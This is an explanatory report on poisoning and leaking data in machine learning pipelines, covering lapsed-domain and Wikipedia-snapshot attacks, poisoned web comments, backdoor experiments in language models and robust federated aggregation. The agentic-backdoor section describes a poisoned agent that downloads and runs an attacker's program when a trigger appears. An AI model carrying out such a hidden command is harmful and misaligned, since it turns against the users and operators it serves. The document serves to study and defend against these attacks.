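# Data poisoning and data leaks in machine learning pipelines: aggregation, feature fusion, migration, packaging and transmission

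## What can be tampered with or leaked on the way from raw data to a trained model?

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a hospital that wants software to detect pneumonia gives a learning algorithm thousands of past X-rays with the doctors' diagnoses, and the algorithm learns from them how to tell which patients are ill. The *pipeline* is every step from collecting the X-rays, through training, to running the finished model. Data in the pipeline can be poisoned or leaked. In *data poisoning*, an attacker alters or adds training data to make the trained model misbehave in a way the attacker chooses. In a *leak*, someone learns something about the patients or the model that they had no right to know.

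Data poisoning predates the current wave of AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a system that generated detection rules for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, explains that a model gets its decision logic from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic.

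Many people can access the data. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how attackers can work together, lists eight roles in an ordinary pipeline: the data's owner, the provider who merges and cleans it, the supplier of code, the supplier of ready-made models, the trainer, the model's owner, the company that runs the model and the client who queries it. Any of them may be *honest-but-curious*, doing the job as prescribed while reading whatever data they can see, or *malicious*, departing from the job at will. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) ranks an attacker's access to data from weak to strong as read, inject, modify and corrupt. An attacker can leak data with read access alone but needs at least inject access to poison it.

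### One dataset, from the ward to the model

In a hypothetical network, 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 records. Each record covers one visit and contains a chest X-ray, a few laboratory values, a doctor's note and a label (pneumonia or no pneumonia).

Tampering can start with the people who create the records. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, documentation personnel, data analysts and research coordinators, who can all add records as part of their job without breaking into any system. A technician who uploads images but has no say over the diagnosis can do damage only through the images. Vassilev and colleagues treat this case separately as *clean-label* poisoning, which usually requires more poisoned examples.

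Next, the network pools the hospitals' records. Abtahi and colleagues calculate that 250 poisoned samples among one hospital's 20,000 (1.25% of its batch) make up only 0.025% of the pooled million, which they think is too small a share for a statistical search for odd records to detect. Pooling also introduces a storage insider, the administrator of the shared database, who can read and modify every hospital's records, whereas a technician can only inject a few. A thief who copies the combined table gets the X-ray, blood results and note together, which is more than any single department held.

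Then engineers convert the data. They shrink images, translate diagnosis codes and put laboratory values on one scale. Mistakes can happen here by accident. For example, a blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L is 126 mg/dL, so a script that confuses the two units can make a patient's blood sugar appear to fall eighteenfold. The NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies list a similar change, from miles to kilometres, among the innocent causes of problems in a running system. An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of error in every record at once by editing the conversion script or a software library it depends on.

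Somebody then packages the result to store and ship it. *Encapsulation* here means wrapping data or a model in a file format, an archive or a container (a bundle that holds a program together with everything it needs to run), not the programming practice of hiding data behind an interface. The package may go to a *hub*, a public site such as Hugging Face from which people download datasets and models. The hub's staff, or anyone who takes over the uploader's account, can then replace the package with another. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats packaging as a separate security boundary because a model arrives with companion files, including the code that runs it, and the user has to trust those too.

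Anyone who controls part of the network route, such as the clinic's Wi-Fi or an internet provider, can copy unencrypted data in transit. They can also alter it if the receiver doesn't check whether it has been changed.

At last the records reach training. *Training* is the repeated adjustment of a model's internal numbers so that its predictions on the examples come closer to the labels. Those numbers are the *weights*. The *gradient* is a list, with one entry per weight, of how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little, and training moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction:

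θ ← θ − η · ∇ℓ(y, f(x))

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a record, y for its label, f(x) for the model's prediction, ℓ for the error and η for the step size. In a model with a single weight that starts at 0 and one measurement, x = 1, logistic regression (a standard formula) turns θx into a probability of pneumonia, initially 0.5. For the usual error measure, the gradient is (prediction − label) × x. If the patient has pneumonia and the label is 1, the gradient is −0.5, and a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to +0.05. If someone has flipped the label to 0, the same calculation gives a gradient of +0.5 and moves the weight to −0.05, with no way to detect that the record is false.

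*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) notes that a poisoner who can make arbitrary changes to the training set can *influence* the model, which is a weaker power than writing the weights directly. The trainer has that stronger power, and whoever runs the training computer may have it too. The host of a central training run also sees all the incoming data unless something shields it, as *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) points out. In *federated learning*, the hospitals keep their records and send only weight changes or gradients, called *updates*, to a central *aggregator*, but the aggregator can still infer things about the patients from the updates. Tampering also remains possible, according to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, because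 participants can poison the shared model and a malicious aggregator can poison the participants.

Few hospitals would train a model from scratch, though. *Pretraining* is the first long training run, on a large general collection of data. *Post-training* later adjusts the weights for particular tasks or ways of answering, using, for instance, the hospital's own records or people's ratings of the model's answers. If a hospital downloads a pretrained model, data that the hospital never saw has already affected how the model behaves.

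Once the model is in use, the company that runs it sees every query, and anyone who can send queries can try to infer information about the training data from the model's outputs. They may try to determine whether a given patient was in the data (*membership inference*), guess a sensitive attribute or reconstruct whole records. Vassilev and colleagues warn that these attacks remain possible even when cryptography kept the data confidential throughout training.

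Attackers in different positions can also help each other. In experiments by Duddu and colleagues, one attacker with full access to a model's internals rebuilt training images and gave them to a second attacker, who was trying to tell whether the training set was evenly balanced by sex or skewed to a ratio of 0.9. On a set of celebrity faces, the second attacker's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% when rebuilt images replaced three quarters of its own reference data; guessing would give 50%. These were small experiments on faces, averaged over three runs, so the figures do not carry over to hospital records, though this kind of cooperation might also work there.

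New records and doctors' corrections then flow back for retraining, and the whole route starts again.

### What a poisoner wants

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. In *availability poisoning*, the attacker tries to make the model too unreliable to use. One early attack put spam full of words from ordinary mail into a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to block ordinary mail. An attacker may instead want the model to fail only on a chosen input, such as one particular patient's scan. Or the attacker may want a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. In the first published backdoor, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on an image. A backdoor requires more from the attacker, who must get the trigger into both the training data and the later input.

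These aims differ in how easy they are to detect. Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on 10,000 held-back records and it gets 9,200 right, or 92%. General damage that causes another 1,500 errors lowers the score to 77%, a drop large enough to be noticed. An error on one chosen patient lowers it only to 91.99%, and only if that patient is in the test set. A backdoor may not change the score at all if its trigger appears in none of the test records. Researchers therefore report a separate figure, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. This measure works well in a laboratory, but a hospital that does not know the trigger cannot compute it.

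The categories can overlap. An attack can target a whole group of patients, and Abtahi and colleagues imagine a radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Doctors might well attribute the missed cancers to health disparities they already know about.

### Checksums, hashes, signatures and encryption

A *checksum* is a short number computed from a file so that the recipient can detect accidental damage. The simplest kind adds up the values. Potassium readings of 4.1, 5.9 and 3.8 sum to 13.8, so if a faulty cable turns the 5.9 into 5.8, the total becomes 13.7 and no longer matches the checksum. But an attacker can hide a patient's worryingly high potassium by lowering the 5.9 to 4.9 and raising the 4.1 to 5.1, because the total is still 13.8.

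A *cryptographic hash* solves this problem. It is also a short fingerprint (SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters whatever the size of the file), but it is designed so that finding other data with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so any edit to the potassium readings would show up as a changed fingerprint.

A file's hash, or fingerprint, reveals tampering only if the recipient has the correct one to compare with. Hash functions are public, so an attacker who can rewrite a file in a shared folder can also compute a new fingerprint for the altered file and overwrite the old one stored next to it. The recipient's check will then pass. A plain checksum has the same weakness. The sender must either sign the fingerprint or send it by a route the attacker cannot write to.

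A *digital signature* lets anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. The hospital hashes the file and computes the signature from the hash and a private key, which it keeps secret. The recipient hashes the file again and uses the hospital's matching public key to check the signature against the new hash. The attacker can still alter the file and recompute the hash, but cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. This assumes that the recipient has the hospital's genuine public key and that nobody has stolen the private one. Trees of hashes and shared signing services extend the scheme to large collections.

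*Encryption* turns data into a form that only holders of the right key can read. It is the main tool against leaks on the network and from stolen disks, but it protects less than people tend to assume. Some methods of encryption let an attacker change the encrypted data, and therefore the decrypted values, without being able to read it. *Authenticated* encryption adds a check that detects such changes. Neither kind stops an administrator who has the key from reading or changing the data.

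"Infeasible" here depends on mathematics that nobody has broken yet. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. In 2025, the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data, and that advice now looks more urgent.

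### Unchanged, authentic, traceable and true

People use "integrity" loosely for several properties that a defender needs to distinguish. NIST's *data integrity* glossary entry defines it narrowly to mean that nobody has altered the data without authorisation in storage, during processing or in transit. *Authenticity* means that the data comes from its stated source. *Provenance* is the record of where the data came from and what people did to it afterwards. *Truth* means that the data matches the world.

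Official definitions of integrity don't always separate it from authenticity and provenance. One that NIST takes from US law includes authenticity, and the one American intelligence agencies use also includes provenance. IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry, in a drilling industry glossary, reprints a helpful note from a 2007 standard for industrial control systems, under which the term covers "constancy of and confidence in data values", not what the values represent or whether their source is trustworthy. Under NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry, the assurance starts when someone creates the signature or authentication code, so it doesn't cover anything that happened earlier.

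A file can be unchanged, authentic and fully traceable, and still be poisoned. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which someone pays 200 to 500 people $100 to $400 each to book real appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which transcription software then adds to their medical records. Suppose the hospital signs each record as soon as it is created and nobody changes it afterwards. The hashes will match, the signature will be genuine, and the log will correctly show the clinic, date, doctor and transcription software, but the next model will still train on invented illnesses.

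Abtahi and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, give it low confidence and know of no precedent. A simpler version needs only one technician who mislabels X-rays before the system signs them. The hospital could catch either only by comparing the records with something outside the file, such as a second doctor's reading, a later test result or the pattern of visits across many patients. They note that hospitals often avoid comparing visits across patients because privacy law makes it awkward.

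## How does altered data get into large training sets, and how little is enough?

Companies pretrain large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) on billions of web pages written by strangers, far more than their staff could read. A hospital, by contrast, knows who enters its records, even if it cannot check every one. The text reaches the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the training sets in this section range from a few billion to 260 billion tokens.

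For years, researchers studied what poisoned data does inside a training set and assumed that an attacker could put it there. That step is hard because someone who alters a random web page can't know whether anyone will collect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that an attacker can get around this by looking up which pages a dataset uses or working out when someone will copy them.

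### Buying web addresses that a dataset still lists

Many image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion captions and web addresses, because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone training on it downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after the curators looked at them. In a *split-view* attack, someone changes the picture at an address in the meantime, so the trainer gets a different image from the one the curators saw.

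The simplest way to alter the data is to buy lapsed domains that a dataset's image links point to. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and decide what every address under it shows. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted the images on domains that had lapsed and were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A later version of their table adds newer datasets and gives somewhat lower shares. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01%, or some 40,000 images. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its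 images.

An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can send altered pictures only to people who download the dataset afterward. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains per dataset, answered every request with an error page and logged who made it. By a strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

The attacker still cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can replace pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues did this to 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted 60% of the time. When they tried instead to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

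They also checked whether anyone had already done this by searching two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. The only match belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

Carlini and colleagues propose that curators publish a cryptographic hash of each image, so that the downloading software can discard any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and they added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program used for about three quarters of the downloads they logged. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

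Uptake may have been slow partly because a strict hash check discards many harmless images along with any poisoned ones. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites routinely resize and re-encode images, which changes their hashes. *Perceptual* hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image that passes. Neither kind of hash can catch an image that was already poisoned when the curators found it.

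### Editing Wikipedia just before someone copies it

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but people who train models download a *snapshot*, a copy of the whole encyclopedia. When Carlini and colleagues studied these snapshots, Wikipedia was making them on the 1st and 20th of each month. In a *frontrunning* attack, somebody edits an article shortly before Wikipedia copies it for the snapshot. Even if a volunteer reverts the edit soon afterwards, it stays in the snapshot.

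Making a snapshot took nearly a day. The software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikipedia published the starting time, so an attacker could estimate when each article's turn would come:

expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

Suppose the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article on aspirin at 9:40. If the next one begins at 1:00, it should reach aspirin at about 10:40. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time of each copy, but its edit history shows which edits were included in the last snapshot and which came too late, which narrows down the time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour on average. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

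From these figures, the researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English Wikipedia snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were easier targets than English, partly because smaller encyclopedias have more predictable snapshots. The researchers calculated these rates from public records and made no edits themselves. They expect bans and limits on editing would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia, but an attacker interested in only a dozen articles would not need to poison that much.

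Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. If volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and copying takes 24 hours, about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from a single edit at a random moment. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections trusted moderators make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would catch 90% of the vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Neither measure would help much with articles that few people watch, or with changes that look correct to a human reader. Researchers at the foundation that runs Wikipedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

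### Comments under ordinary web pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. Most of the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could poison this larger source through comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers used test websites and saved copies of pages.

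A planted comment has to get past several obstacles. The page must have a comment section in the first place, and Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. The comment must then survive *text extraction*, in which software strips away menus and layout and keeps the main text. They replaced real comments with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and 71.9% came through. Last come the filters that developers use to improve their data. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let 28.8% of the pages through, a test for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of what was left, which makes 5.5% overall. Multiplying the three stages gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set:

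0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the final set (the reason for that number comes below), an attacker would have to try about 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Because 96.6% of pages have nowhere to comment, the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account. An attacker who sticks to these would have to search about 820,000 pages, assuming that these pages survive the later stages as often as the others.

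The real chance could be even lower, since Graf and colleagues could not see websites' internal spam protections. They also tested only Dolma 3's filters, and the large AI companies may use different ones.

The content of a comment had little effect on whether its page passed the filters. Pages with the planted text passed about as often as pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%), and using an AI model to revise the comments over several rounds did not raise that rate. This makes sense if the filters score whole pages, since one comment is a small part of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post.

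Some developers now also have an AI model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. False claims that one brand is better than another survived this rewriting in 65.3% of documents, while an artificial trigger survived in 6.7% and random characters in only 1.2%. Rewriting may therefore remove most strange-looking poison but leave many fluent false claims in place.

Advertising failed as a route into the training data, even though anyone can pay to have text appear on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves each page before the scripts that fetch advertisements have run. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but the advertisements sat in separate frames that the browser seals off from the page's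 own text. The little text that did appear came from Google's automatic suggestions and stray code, which an advertiser doesn't control.

### Where the figure of 250 documents comes from

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that a bigger training set needs proportionally more poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion *parameters* (weights). Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computing well, so the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The other half were models of the two smallest sizes, which got either half or double that ratio. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

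The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, a score that is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, yet the backdoor worked equally well in both. One plausible reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples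 to learn something, which could make up for the dilution.

They found the same pattern when they poisoned post-training instead. Using OpenAI's public service, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

People have since repeated the number without its context. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, tells businesses that it takes "fewer than 300 poisoned files to mislead a LLM". The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. The pretrained models produced gibberish, which a user would notice at once, and Souly and colleagues measured it before any post-training. They say they did not show that an attack survives the realistic post-training a commercial model goes through. They also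 tested only language models, so the number doesn't carry over to other systems, such as a hospital's X-ray classifier.

A side experiment built the switch to German into an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and further training then removed it almost entirely. But that further training used German questions with English answers, nearly the exact opposite of the backdoor. A developer who didn't know the hidden behaviour could not choose examples so well suited to removing it.

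### From gibberish to a harmful command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced a more dangerous backdoor from pretraining data to a finished *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by itself, in this case by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Since the attacker can replace that program at any time, the backdoor would let them do almost anything the agent has permission to do.

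The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages: imitating worked examples, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and practising computer tasks with automatic marking.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the attacker doesn't have to plant because such paths already occur on the company's own computers.

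With the file-path trigger, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once on 92.7% of the test requests when given 32 tries at each. On a single try, the rate was 50.9%. Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-try measure is fair because a real agent would meet the trigger repeatedly. The rare string was much less effective, at 10.5% over 32 tries and 1.8% on one.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate over 32 tries averaged only 30.2% before post-training, when the model could not yet act as an agent. The rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, because the clean training in computer use also gave the model the skills to carry out the attack.

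The controls are strong evidence that the poison caused this behavior. Models trained the same way without the poison never issued the command, even with the trigger present. Poisoned models never issued it on a standard set of 300 computer tasks, and issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on test requests with the rare string removed. They also scored as well as clean models on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest), so a developer who measured only performance would not have detected the poisoning.

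The wording of the poison also mattered. Fake conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger had little effect, with 3.2% success over 32 tries for the largest model and the file-path trigger. Ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact produced the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that a model absorbs such a statement as knowledge, and that clean post-training never contradicts it. These documents are also harder to filter out because they lack the recognisable format of fake conversations.

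These doses were much larger than those in the gibberish experiments. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a training set of 100 billion tokens contains 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The table shows both studies on the same scale.

| Study and model | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
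| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Rare string | 100 | 168,000 | 0.00006% | No working backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Rare string | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | File path | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0% after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% over 32 tries |
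| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% over 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Rare string | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% over 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | File path | About 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% over 32 tries |

About half a million tokens of poison reliably produced gibberish in one study but a harmful command on only 1.4% of requests in the other. That 1.4% comes from a single training run, as does the 0.8% for 20 times as much poison, so the lower rate with more poison probably means nothing. The agents in the other study had to learn something harder, an exact command in a format they hadn't seen yet, and the backdoor then had to last through three more stages of training. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them explains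 the difference between the studies.

Hu and colleagues found no effect from 250 poisoned documents in any of five runs. But document length varies between studies, and their documents were only about 200 tokens each, so the total was an eighth of the amount of poisoned text that was enough to make models produce gibberish.

The estimate for web comments has the same problem. Graf and colleagues took the target of 250 from the gibberish experiments, but a comment of 37.5 words is only about 50 tokens long. No experiment has settled whether the attack's success depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens. If it depends on documents, trying 190,000 pages may be enough, but if it depends on tokens, the attacker needs some 8,400 surviving comments and has to try more than six million pages.

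### Are larger models easier to poison?

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models may be more vulnerable, after finding that the attack's success rate rose with model size. With the file-path trigger, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Success also rose with model size when the trigger was the rare string, but the rates were lower.

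Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters on text that included biased comparisons, such as claims that Citroën makes better cars than Renault, and measured how often each model favored the attacker's brand. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, that rate rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After the models were trained to follow instructions using clean data, the smallest kept 7.4 of the 18.6 points it had gained (40%), while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0 (14%).

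The amount of poison makes this contrast sharper. Graf and colleagues held the *share* of poison fixed while giving larger models more text. Their largest model trained on 52 million tokens of poison, 20 times as many as the smallest model's 2.6 million, and still lost more of the effect. In the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, every model trained on the same 100 million tokens.

The two studies planted very different things, which may explain most of their disagreement. A preference for Citroën has no trigger and can appear whenever the model talks about cars, so ordinary training on good answers has a chance to correct it. A backdoor isn't triggered during clean post-training, so that training has no bad output to correct. Graf and colleagues also drew their poisoned data from only 40 questions and answers per pair of brands, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics,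 which may have taught the models something more general. The measurements differed too, since the preference score picks up slight shifts in probability, whereas a harmful command either appears or doesn't.

The trend that Hu and colleagues report is also uncertain. It comes from three model sizes, with three training runs each, and results varied widely between runs. For the middle model, the success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. In their cheaper runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, the trend did not hold. The success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Those were single runs on training sets of different sizes, so they don't refute the trend, but they don't support it either.

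Together, the experiments provide fairly good evidence that size does not protect a model against a backdoor with a trigger, but much less evidence that size makes a model more vulnerable.

How poisoning affects the largest commercial models is unknown. The biggest model in these studies had 13 billion parameters and no post-training, and the biggest that went through full post-training had 4 billion. If a backdoor needs a fixed number of tokens, as the gibberish experiments suggest, 420,000 might be enough for a model trained on 15 trillion. If it needs a fixed share of 0.1%, the attacker would have to supply 15 billion, over 35,000 times as many. The main experiments with agents don't show which is true, because every model was trained on the same amount of poison in the same amount of text.

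Companies also increasingly add a phase between pretraining and post-training in which they train the model on extra high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this affects a backdoor. They expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, which is a reasonable worry but an extrapolation from small models.

### Deliberate poisoning in 2026

Some people now openly poison training data to protest against the AI industry. A project called Poison Fountain started in January 2026. According to Futurism, it aims to damage AI companies' models by feeding faulty code and other bad data to their *crawlers*, the programs that collect web pages. Its members reportedly work for large American AI companies.

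The figure of 250 documents shouldn't be applied to Poison Fountain, because it is for backdoors, which change what a model does in one rare situation. Poison Fountain aims to make the model worse in general, which is called availability poisoning. Clean text constantly counteracts this, because the web also contains a great deal of working code. Carlini and colleagues note that large models cope well with random errors in their training data. Deliberate errors could do more harm than random ones, but the project would presumably need far more than a few hundred pages.

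It may also reach fewer crawlers than its name suggests. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums, fetches poisoned material and serves it on hidden pages of the forum. By default, it also lists those pages in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, so the poisoned material can reach only crawlers that ignore the file.

False stories posted online have also appeared in AI answers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a group on the discussion site Reddit that had gathered 46,000 followers by August. A false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies got into the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summaries. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes inventing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots were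 repeating the claim within 24 hours.

That is too fast for training to be the cause. The chatbots almost certainly searched the web and summarised the page, and the story about Trump may have reached DuckDuckGo's summaries in the same way. Such a lie can do damage, but it disappears from the answers once the page is gone or the search engine ignores it. A model that has learned something in training keeps it until someone trains it out. None of these reports measured a change in a trained model. Futurism left open how many websites would join Poison Fountain and whether the companies' filters would remove what it serves.

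## Can one dishonest participant spoil a model trained from many parties' updates?

A participant in federated learning has a much larger share of the training process than someone who poisons web data by hiding a few documents among billions. If the 50 hospitals train a model this way, each supplies a fiftieth of every change to the model, and nobody else can look at the records behind its contribution.

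Training goes in rounds. The aggregator sends the current model to all participants or to a random selection of them. Each one trains it for a while on its own records, subtracts the old weights from the new ones and returns the difference as its update. The aggregator then averages the updates, counting participants with more records more heavily, and adds the result to the old model:

new model = old model + Σ (nᵢ / n) · uᵢ

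Here uᵢ is participant i's update, nᵢ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records held by all participants in the round. If a hospital with 30,000 records sends an update that would raise a weight by 0.10, and one with 10,000 sends an update that would lower it by 0.02, the weight rises by 0.75 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.07. The aggregator then sends out the new model and the next round begins.

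This weighted average is still the norm. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, examined 14 federated learning platforms. All 14 offered the weighted average, and 11 had no defence against poisoned updates.

### What one false update does to an average

Suppose five participants with equally many records each send an update for a single weight. Four honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth sends 50. The average is 54 ÷ 5 = 10.8, more than ten times the honest average of 1.0. The fifth participant can produce almost any outcome this way. To move the weight by −1, it sends −9, because (4.0 − 9) ÷ 5 = −1. It needs only a rough estimate of the other updates, which it can get by training on its own records.

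The aggregator cannot check the 50 or the record count against the participant's records, so a participant could also exaggerate the count to gain influence.

How much damage an attacker can do depends on what they control. A technician who mislabels X-rays changes only the data. The hospital's software still computes the update by ordinary training, which limits the updates the attacker can produce. Someone who controls that software can write any numbers into the update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) calls the first attack *data poisoning* and the second *model poisoning*, and treats the second as stronger but much harder to arrange.

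### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The obvious remedy is to replace the average with something that a single extreme value cannot drag away.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes each weight separately, sorts the participants' values and uses the middle one. For the five values above, that is 1.0. The *trimmed mean* also takes each weight separately, but drops the m highest and m lowest values and averages the rest. With m = 1, it drops 0.9 and 50, which leaves (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) ÷ 3 = 1.03.

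*Krum* compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the smallest total. Here n is now the number of updates, and m is the number of dishonest participants Krum should withstand. In this example, it uses two neighbours. The total is 0.01 for each 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, and nearly 4,800 for 50, so Krum picks 1.0. A variant, *Multi-Krum*, picks several updates this way and averages them.

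In theory, these rules tolerate many dishonest participants. The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half are false, which allows 24 dishonest hospitals out of 50. The trimmed mean has the same limit, because some values must remain after it drops 2m. Krum needs more than 2m + 2 updates, which allows 23. Multi-Krum tolerates fewer, because averaging c updates requires n − c > 2m + 2. If it keeps 25 of the 50, it can withstand only 11. Shejwalkar and colleagues quote a more cautious theoretical limit of 25% for both Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

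The trimmed mean and Krum also require the aggregator to guess m, the number of dishonest participants. Suppose two of the five participants are dishonest and the values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 50 and 50. A trimmed mean that drops only one value from each end gives 17.4.

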